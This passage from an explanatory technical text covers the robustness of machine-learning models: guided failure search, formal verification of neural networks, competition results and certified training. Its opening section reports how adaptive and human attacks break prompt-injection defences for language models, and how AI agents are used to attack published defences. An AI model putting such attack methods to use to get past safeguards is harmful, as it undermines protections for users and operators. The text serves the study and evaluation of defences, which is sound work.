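| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign had reported that a standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, so the defence holds in at most 98% of cases. The adaptive attack lowered this upper bound from 98% to 4%.

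The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different tasks. They also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. A detector that stops careless attackers has some value, as the researchers acknowledge, but a company can't rely on it against someone willing to work on the problem for a few days.

People were still better attackers than programs. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants succeeded in every scenario. The humans were credited with a scenario if any one of the hundreds of participants succeeded, but a public chatbot faces far more than 500 potential attackers.

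Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. An image attack has a clear limit, such as changing each colour value by at most 8 steps, while a chatbot's user can type anything. Gradients are less useful because text changes in whole words or word fragments. It can also be unclear whether an attack has succeeded. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A success rate based on a faulty judge isn't a reliable upper or lower bound. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their attacks by hand. A defence can also reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing every request, so the rate means little without a measure of how useful the model remains.

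### A list of known attacks is a test set

Suppose a defence blocks all 1,000 prompts in a published collection. If these were a random sample of future attacks, the rule of three would put the attack success rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But people wrote the prompts to fool older models, and the next attacker will write new ones after studying this defence. Ordinary test sets also go out of date, as road signs and cameras change, but those changes aren't made to fool the classifier.

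Designers often train on a collection of known attacks or adjust the defence until it blocks them. Testing on that collection then tends to overstate robustness to new attacks, just as a test set overstates a model's performance once developers have used it to choose the model. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences that block nearly every attack in public collections are often among the easiest to break with new ones.

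AutoAttack can also become a weaker test over time, because designers may tune new defences to it. This is partly why RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. Conversely, according to Croce and colleagues, researchers had tried new attacks so often on the same two public defences that some attacks may have become specialised to them.

The remedy is to keep producing new attacks, which used to require experts. AI agents can now do some of this work, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In 2025 the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark tested whether agents could break published defences for image classifiers. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of the real ones. Today's models are much stronger, so the second figure is probably out of date. *Claudini* (2026) argues that any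 new defence should at least survive attacks devised by AI research agents.

Developers can also train on the new attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to attack other models so that those models could learn from many varied attacks. This method resembles the adversarial training that has held up for images more closely than training on a fixed list of attacks does. A model trained this way still needs testing by other attackers, since it may have learned to resist only that agent's attacks.

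According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the image defences that have withstood attacks are adversarial training and methods that come with a proof of robustness. Adversarial training scales badly to large models, and the proofs typically apply only to very small changes to the image.

### Finding rare failures faster

Adversarial search is also useful when there is no attacker, because it can focus on the situations where a learned controller is most likely to fail.

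In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on two simulated tasks. One controller drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell. After about 300,000 training trials, the typical humanoid controller let the body fall once in 110,000 trials. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random trials, more than training used, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

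With so few failures, a program can't learn what causes them. The researchers therefore trained a network on runs of earlier versions of the same controller, which had failed far more often during training. The network predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the joints. The search then draws many random starting conditions, runs the controller on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the controller fails.

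| Median result | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Time to find a crash | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Trials to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Time to find a fall | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

The median saving across individual controllers was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, so the time saving was smaller, at 27-fold and 61-fold.

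Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, so Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate their frequency. If f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from starting condition x, the method picks x with probability proportional to its natural frequency times √f(x), and weights each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x). A condition with a predicted risk of 1% therefore gets ten times as many tests, relative to its natural frequency, as one with a risk of 0.01%, and each of its failures counts a tenth as much.

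Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 guided trials instead of 11,000 random ones for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. Better estimates also helped in choosing between controllers. Of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, 36 never fell in random testing, so it could not distinguish between them. Guided testing quickly exposed the weak ones and led to the choice of a version more than three times as reliable.

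The researchers also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this usually found failures faster than random testing, taking a median of 10,000 trials. But one controller had learned to handle every old case while still failing on others, and in the driving task the old cases produced no failures.

Guided search can also miss failures, because it assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to its weaker predecessors. Even with a poor predictor, the estimated failure rate is correct on average, as long as no condition that can cause a failure gets a predicted risk of zero. But if the predictor badly underestimates the risk of some condition, a limited number of trials will usually miss the failures it causes, and the estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which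 at most doubles the number of trials. Finding a failure unlike any seen in the earlier controllers then depends on the random tests.

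## How is a property of a neural network proved for every input in a region?

When every attack on a photograph has failed, only a proof can show that it is robust. A verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ of the output, and tries to decide whether

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

For the road-sign classifier, X could be every image within ε of one photograph, and ψ could be "the score for 'stop' is the highest". In practice verifiers turn the question round, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain. They look for a counterexample:

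$$\exists x \in X:\ \neg\psi(f(x))$$

A counterexample is an input in the region X for which the network violates the property. The property is false if a counterexample exists, and it is proved if the verifier can show that none does. Many tools reduce the property to a single number, such as the score for "stop" minus the highest score of any other class, and check whether that number stays above zero everywhere in X.

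### Why exact answers can take so long

The networks that people verify mostly alternate between two operations. The first multiplies the inputs by weights and adds the products. The second passes each sum z through a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, z). Without ReLUs the problem would be easy, because a linear function over a box reaches its lowest value at a corner, and the signs of the weights determine which corner.

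A ReLU is "on" if its input z is above zero, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. The network is linear once every unit's state is fixed, but k units have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many units never change state within X, so only the *unstable* ones, whose range of z includes both signs, add to the difficulty.

No shortcut is likely to work for every network, because ReLUs can encode logic puzzles. Such a puzzle has true-or-false variables a, b, c and so on, and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when they break the example condition and 0 when they satisfy it. The network's output is the sum of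 these expressions for all the variables and conditions, so it is zero only at a solution of the puzzle. The property "the output is always above zero" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

Puzzles of this kind are *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving that the counterexample search for ReLU networks is also NP-complete. This result concerns the worst case, and tools can still solve some instances. The annual verification competition includes 100 puzzles encoded in a similar way, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them in 2026.

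### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

$$f(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The task is to prove that f(x) is above zero for every x from −1 to 1. A person can see that the two ReLUs add up to |x|, so the true minimum is 0.5, at x = −1 and x = 1. A verifier has to prove that f(x) is positive by applying general rules.

*Interval arithmetic* is the method that needs the least computation. It tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. Both ReLUs range from 0 to 1, so f is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The proof fails, although the property is true, because the calculation includes the case where both ReLUs equal 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

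*Linear bound propagation* remembers that both units depend on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Therefore

$$f(x) \ge 1.5 - \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{1-x}{2} = 0.5$$

The x terms cancel, and the proof succeeds.

*Splitting* the input interval at 0 also works. From 0 to 1, the second ReLU is always 0 and the first is at most 1, so f is at least 0.5. From −1 to 0, the roles are reversed and the bound is the same. Interval arithmetic is enough on each half because one ReLU is fixed at 0, which rules out the impossible case where both equal 1.

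### Linear bounds in larger networks

CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, applies the same idea to networks with many layers. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is the (z + 1)/2 used above.

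To find a lower bound on the output, CROWN works backwards from the last layer. It replaces each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line, because a larger ReLU value would make the output smaller. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line. The resulting bound is a linear function of the original inputs, which is easy to minimise. α-CROWN refines this method by adjusting the slope λ of each lower line to make the final bound as high as possible. Every λ in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make the proof fail but can't make it prove something false.

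Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds as networks get deeper, because at each layer it ignores how the previous layer's outputs are related. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by replacing linear bounds with intervals in parts of some handwritten-digit classifiers. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six. Intervals are still useful as a fast first pass, and CROWN can get l and u from them.

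Linear bounds are also loose for most networks. If the lower bound is below zero and no attack has found a counterexample, the verifier can use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. It can split the input region, as in the worked example, which suits networks with few inputs. For images, tools usually pick an unstable ReLU and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. Once the lower bound for a part rises above zero, the verifier has proved the property there and continues with the remaining parts. In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with each additional ReLU.

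The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, is fast because it calculates bounds for thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor (GPU), whereas older methods solved a separate optimisation problem for each part. The "β" refers to extra adjustable numbers that incorporate the fixed on-or-off states into the linear bounds.

### Exact solvers and reachable sets

Other verifiers use a general-purpose solver. Reluplex belongs to a family called *SMT* (satisfiability modulo theories), which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. In the example, a counterexample needs a + b to be at least 1.5, where a and b are the outputs of the two ReLUs. Reluplex first ignores the exact link between x, a and b, so it might try x = 0 and a = b = 1. It then detects that a should be 0 and tries to repair the values. If repairs keep failing, it splits the problem into cases. If x ≥ 0,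 then b is 0 and a is at most 1, and if x ≤ 0, then a is 0 and b is at most 1. Neither case allows a total of 1.5, so no counterexample exists.

NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also learns from failed cases. Once it finds that certain units can't all be on together, it skips every later case with that combination.

*Mixed-integer programming* gives each unstable ReLU a switch d that must be 0 or 1. MIPVerify, published by Tjeng and colleagues in 2019, uses this approach. For the first ReLU of the example, the conditions are

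$$a \ge 0,\quad a \ge x,\quad a \le d,\quad a \le x + 1 - d$$

The constraints force a = x when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0. If the solver temporarily lets d take fractional values, the highest possible a is (x + 1)/2, the same line that CROWN uses. The solver starts from this approximation and branches on the switches where it is too loose.

*Reachable-set* methods push the input region through the network layer by layer. In the example, the possible pairs (a, b) form an L, with one segment from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and another from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The lowest value of f on the L is 0.5. Interval arithmetic replaces the L with a square, and f is −0.5 at the square's corner (1, 1). Linear bounds cut the square down to a triangle without that corner. In a large network, exact sets can break into a huge number of pieces, so tools often enclose them in simpler shapes.

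| Method | Lower bound on f in the example | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound | 0.5, after one split | Yes | Yes, if it can split every unstable ReLU |
| SMT and mixed-integer solvers | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Exact reachable sets | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Enclosing shapes | Depends on the shape | Yes | No |

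Even if a verification method is sound, a program that implements it can have bugs or rounding errors. Some verifiers therefore output a proof that a separate program can check. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) cut the size of such proofs by 37% to 82%, while slowing the verifier by 7% to 20%.

### Giving up certainty for tighter bounds

A verifier can also estimate the range of each hidden unit by running the network on random inputs from X. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses such estimates in CROWN-style bounds. On a toy network with two inputs, the exact output range was −33 to 18.9, while interval arithmetic gave −56 to 32. Sampling avoids much of this overestimate. On image classifiers, the method certified, with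 at least 99% confidence, values of ε up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by worst-case verifiers.

Marzari and colleagues argue that strict verification can be too conservative, because a single bad input, however rare, invalidates a whole region. This argument is fair for random disturbances but much weaker against an attacker, who looks for the inputs that sampling is likely to miss. They start from a statistical result, similar to the rule of three, that limits the share of the region that may break the estimated bounds but doesn't reduce it to zero. They also estimate how large the violations can be, but the guarantee is still probabilistic and not a proof for every input.

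### What the tools could solve in 2025

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested these tools every year since 2020. The organisers run them on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit that is often about 100 seconds per problem. A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 right answers earn. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

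Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, their scores on the 16 main benchmarks were:

| Tool | Score out of 1,600 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 |
| CORA | 987.2 |
| NNV | 796.4 |
| nnenum | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in these benchmarks, or 95%. All 124 that it left unsolved were about image classifiers. Counting nine additional benchmarks, it solved every problem in 16 of the 25. These included 186 problems about aircraft collision avoidance, 1,080 about classifying sentences and 150 about detecting malware. Here are its results on the other nine:

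| Benchmark | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 94 | 5 | 1% |
| Road signs | 0 | 43 | 4% |
| Power-grid control | 58 | 5 | 9% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 137 | 38 | 12.5% |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 22 | 131 | 15% |
| Object detection | 61 | 0 | 15% |
| Networks rewritten to be harder to verify | 151 | 20 | 22% |
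| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 29 | 35.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 125 | 0 | 37.5% |

A problem is often "solved" because a tool found a counterexample, not because it proved the property. The road-sign row covers the 45 problems of Postovan and Erașcu. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of them, and no tool proved any. Since only two problems remained open, at least seven of the nine pairs of a network and a photograph must fail even at the smallest ε, where each colour value can change by only one step. These classifiers scored up to 96% on German test images.

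The benchmark of rewritten networks shows that the difficulty of proving a property depends on how a network is constructed as well as on the function it computes. The benchmark consists of problems from earlier competitions, with the networks changed so that more of their ReLUs are unstable but every input still produces the same output. The same properties hold as before, but they take longer to prove.

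A high share of solved problems also needs checking. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, far more than α,β-CROWN. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that were off by up to a millionth because of rounding, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and NNV fell from first place on that benchmark to a score of zero.

### The July 2026 results

Thirteen tools competed in 2026 on a larger set of 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. It solved 94% of the problems and gave one wrong answer. The benchmarks have changed too much to compare that 94% directly with the 95% in 2025.

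Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6 points and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the problems on the sentence-classification benchmark, but penalties for 86 wrong or unsupported answers reduced its score there to zero.

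An entry called SuperSimple, which runs a standard attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, gives some idea of what the more elaborate methods add. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

α,β-CROWN made little progress on the hardest image problems. The share it solved rose from 87.5% to 88.5% on Tiny ImageNet and fell from 62.5% to 61.5% on the vision transformers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Its results may be correct, but this benchmark can't confirm them because its designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. A faulty tool that always reported "proved" might also get a perfect score.

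### How far does verification scale?

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for VGGNet16. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems for them unsolved.

The size of the input region explains much of why tools can verify some large networks. The VGGNet16 problems range from changing all 150,528 colour values to changing a single pixel, and when only one pixel can change, most of the network's behaviour is fixed in advance. Another benchmark contains a network with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several tools solve it completely. The camera benchmark also has narrow regions, with typical camera movements of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, far less than any real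 robot vibrates.

For the vision transformers, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can change by up to one step out of 255, which is invisible to a person. Transformers are also harder to verify because they combine their inputs in ways that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. To make the problems feasible, the designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

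Verification can time out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe an experiment that checked six such classifiers on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. For the worst network, 14% of the images remained undecided.

Verifying many images together can save time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, group images that activate similar units and merge their regions at an intermediate layer. If the joint proof succeeds, it covers every image in the group. If it fails, the verifier removes the image that seems most likely to have caused the failure and checks it alone. This reduced the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5, on fairly small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

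Memory also limits these proofs, because standard tools need the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting this data across two GPUs. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but loosened the bounds in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights gave exactly the same bounds as one GPU and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. They used this second method to complete a proof for a CIFAR-100 classifier from the competition. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, and neither method splits them. Adding GPUs also doesn't stop the number of cases from growing exponentially.

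For language models, the proofs cover far less than the name "language verification" suggests. In the competition's sentence benchmark, an existing language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network with 128 hidden units classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers collected reworded versions of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing their lists, and asked only whether the tiny network gives the same answer throughout the box. Of the 1,080 boxes in 2026, 418 passed and 662 contained a counterexample.

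A proof for one of these boxes doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not match any real sentence. Solving any of the competition problems wouldn't come close to proving how a chatbot will behave in conversation. Research on verifying GPT-type models has begun, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step "towards" verifying large ones.

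### A certified score still depends on a test set

Proofs of local robustness start from particular photographs, usually from a test set. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test photographs that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label can't change within ε.

Suppose a verifier proves that a network is robust around 6,000 of 10,000 test photographs. Those 6,000 results are as certain as any mathematical proof. But the 60% success rate is a sample average, so it has the same weaknesses as an ordinary accuracy score when used to estimate how often the verifier would succeed on new photographs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that the network is not guaranteed to be robust around inputs outside the test set.

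The certified regions are also isolated from each other. Any two images in the MNIST test set of handwritten digits differ by at least 0.33 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so with ε = 0.1 no two regions touch. All 10,000 regions together would fill at most about one part in 10⁵⁴⁴ of the space of possible images. Nearly all of that space is meaningless static, so the fraction exaggerates the problem, but many new digits could still fall outside every certified region.

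A verifier can also run on each new image as it arrives. If the network gives the same label throughout the region around the received image, an attacker who altered each pixel by at most ε can't have changed the label, because the original image lies inside that region. Checking robustness this way doesn't depend on a test set, but it doesn't show that the label is correct, since a classifier that labels every image "stop" is perfectly robust. Waiting even a few seconds for the verifier would also be too long for a moving car.

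### Can a proof cover all inputs?

Taken literally, *global robustness* means local robustness around every possible input. No useful classifier can have this property, because a network that labels some images "stop" and others "priority road" must have a boundary where the label changes, and images just on either side of it get different labels. Workable definitions exempt inputs near the boundary, for example by requiring robustness only where the winning score leads by a minimum margin.

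A limit on how fast the scores can change gives one such guarantee. Suppose the gap between the top two scores can never change by more than L times the largest change in any single input value. Any input with a gap above Lε is then robust, and engineers can check the gap just by running the network. In the worked example, f(0) = 1.5 and f changes by at most 1 for each unit of x, so f can't reach zero anywhere between −1 and 1.

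A good value for L is hard to find. A simple method multiplies the sizes of the weights along each path through the network and adds up the results. In the example, this gives L = 2, because the method assumes that both ReLUs can be on together. The guaranteed minimum is then 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, the same failure as with interval arithmetic. Exact methods would find L = 1, but they need a lot of computation for large networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that verifiers for global robustness can't handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

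Proofs over a whole input space are more practical when a network has only a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. One competition benchmark uses networks that certify the safety of a controller. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and take two to six numbers as input, such as positions and speeds. The property has to hold for every combination of inputs within fixed limits. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems in the benchmark, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

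Researchers have tried to define a much more meaningful region for image networks than "all images within ε of this photograph" by adding a second network that generates the images. In one benchmark, the generator draws a road scene from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that vary the surroundings. The verifier can then check whether a vision network estimates the distance correctly for every scene within given ranges of those numbers. In 2025, several tools solved all 21 problems in this benchmark, with nine proofs and 12 counterexamples. But a proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, and a real camera may record something else.

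## Can a network be trained so that its robustness is provable?

Verifiers usually check a network after it has been trained, and some networks are almost impossible to verify even though most attacks on them fail. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared ways of training the same seven-layer image classifier. With adversarial training, it kept 72.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2 of its 255 steps. But when they ran a complete verifier on the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds for each, it did not prove the network robust on any of them.

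Ten images is a small sample, since a verifier that succeeds on 26% of images would fail on all ten in 5% of such trials. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tried 500 images on a similar network and obtained proofs for 1.2%. For Tiny ImageNet photographs, with changes of one step, De Palma obtained proofs for 17.4%, although Mao and colleagues had again found none in ten.

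*Certified training* means training a network so that a verifier can prove properties of it. A verifier has to check separate cases for each ReLU that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Adversarial training leaves fewer of these ReLUs than ordinary training, but usually still too many for the verifier to finish its proofs.

### Minimising an upper bound

The worst-case loss on a training image is too hard to calculate, but it lies between two numbers that are easy to calculate:

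$$\ell(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} \ell(f(x+\delta), y) \;\le\; \bar{\ell}(x, y)$$

Adversarial training reduces the left side, which is the loss on the worst image that an attack found, while certified training reduces the right side, which is a verifier's upper bound on the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an upper bound below ln 2 (about 0.69) proves that the network classifies every image in the region correctly.

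The simplest kind of certified training is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which uses interval arithmetic to calculate the upper bound. For each training image, the program goes through these steps:

1. It starts with a box whose centre c is the image and whose half-width r is ε for every colour value.
2. At a layer with weights W and offsets b, it replaces the centre with Wc + b and the half-width with |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed.
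3. At a ReLU, it replaces any negative end of an interval with 0.
4. At the output, it takes the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest possible score for every other label. It then calculates the loss as if the network had produced those scores.
5. It adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

The small network from the previous section illustrates the last step. With adjustable weights w and v on its two ReLUs, it computes f(x) = 1.5 − w·ReLU(x) − v·ReLU(−x). When w = v = 1, the true minimum between −1 and 1 is 0.5, but the interval bound is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. IBP training therefore lowers both weights. At w = v = 0.7, the bound is 0.1 and the proof succeeds, while the true minimum has risen to 0.8. The network was already robust, but training made it flatter than necessary so that a crude method could prove its robustness. In a classifier, this flatness limits how strongly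 the scores can respond to real differences between images.

Training with the full ε from the start tends to fail, because the intervals widen at every layer and the bound becomes uselessly large. The usual remedy, described by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, is to start with small random weights, train briefly on the ordinary loss, then raise ε gradually from zero. Some engineers also shift the emphasis gradually from the ordinary loss to the bound. The final ε is sometimes larger than the one they intend to certify.

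IBP training makes networks simpler to analyse. For handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that the share of ReLUs changing state near an image was about a third as large after IBP training as after a strong form of adversarial training.

### Why looser bounds often train better

The most successful training methods use interval arithmetic, even though CROWN gives tighter bounds. One explanation is that training follows gradients, and interval bounds change continuously with the weights, while a tighter bound can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, a common version of CROWN gives the line below the ReLU a slope of 1 if u is larger than −l, and a slope of 0 otherwise. With l = −1, raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the low end of that line from 0 to −1, so the final bound can jump.

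*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work showing that IBP training produces networks for which interval bounds are fairly tight, while training with other bounds does not. Interval bounds are therefore looser on an ordinary network than on one trained with IBP.

The pattern has exceptions. CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the final output with CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for good training settings and reached 60.9% certified accuracy with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 56.0% for plain IBP. At ε = 8/255, plain IBP did better, with 35.4% compared with 34.4% for CROWN-IBP.

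### Mixing attacks with bounds

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so newer methods aim for something in between. SABR first attacks the image, then applies IBP only to a small box around the worst point that the attack found. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$(1-\tau)\,\ell(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), y) + \tau\,\bar{\ell}(x, y)$$

Neither result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust. A verifier has to prove that after training.

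In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, mixing helped a lot on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. IBP reached 67.5% ordinary accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy, compared with 77.9% and 63.6% for SABR and 78.8% and 64.4% for MTL-IBP. At ε = 8/255, mixing raised ordinary accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but certified accuracy was between 35.2% and 35.5% for all three methods. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress at larger values of ε has stalled.

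Networks trained on mixed losses take more work to verify. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its published settings for ε = 2/255, CROWN alone certified 46.3% of the test images, while the original paper reported 62.8% with a complete verifier. For plain IBP, CROWN alone matched the published figure. Maleki and Adibi also point out that a network trained for one verifier can do badly with another, so a low certified accuracy may partly reflect a mismatch between the training and the verifier.

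Melis and colleagues used a similar mixed loss and varied the weight on the interval bound from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As they lowered the weight, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose steadily. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight was too small to keep the network verifiable.

De Palma's method and that of Melis and colleagues both add a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. The new network learns to imitate the teacher while the interval bound keeps it verifiable. In De Palma's version, the new network copies the teacher's internal signals. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six training runs. Ordinary accuracy rose from 79.8% to 81.6%.

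Small gains need this kind of repetition because Kaulen and colleagues found that results varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points when only the random seed changed. The version by Melis and colleagues, which copies the teacher's output probabilities, beat earlier networks of the same type by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

Published figures are also too high because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings by looking at test results, a familiar problem with ordinary test sets. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search for settings using images set aside from the training data. At ε = 2/255, the results were worse for every method. Each proof is still valid, but the share of test images with a proof overstates the share to expect among new images.

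### A majority vote over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* changes how a classifier answers instead of bounding what happens inside it. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) credits the resulting guarantee to a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues. If noise leaves a copy with the winning label with probability at least p, no change to the image smaller than a Euclidean distance of

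$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof does not depend on the network's layers. Moving an image by a distance r moves its cloud of noisy copies by r. The share of copies labelled "stop" falls fastest when the boundary of the "stop" region is flat and the image moves straight towards it. The share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here the formula gives a guarantee because the flat boundary is the worst case, but the guarantee covers only the vote, not the underlying network.

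Nobody knows the true probability, so p has to be a lower confidence limit calculated from a sample. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. At a 0.1% error level, the highest p that the sample supports is

$$p = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is then about 3.8, so the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, however robust the vote really is. The bound on p comes from the rule of three, with 6.9 in place of 3 because the confidence is 99.9% instead of 95%. Using 10 million copies would raise the maximum radius only to about 4.8σ.

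The guarantee is therefore statistical. For any given image, there is up to a 0.1% chance that unlucky noise makes the certified radius too large. But this is much better than the assurance we get from testing random points near the image and finding no errors, because if the lower limit on p is correct, the theorem covers every image within R, including a rare one that only an attacker would find.

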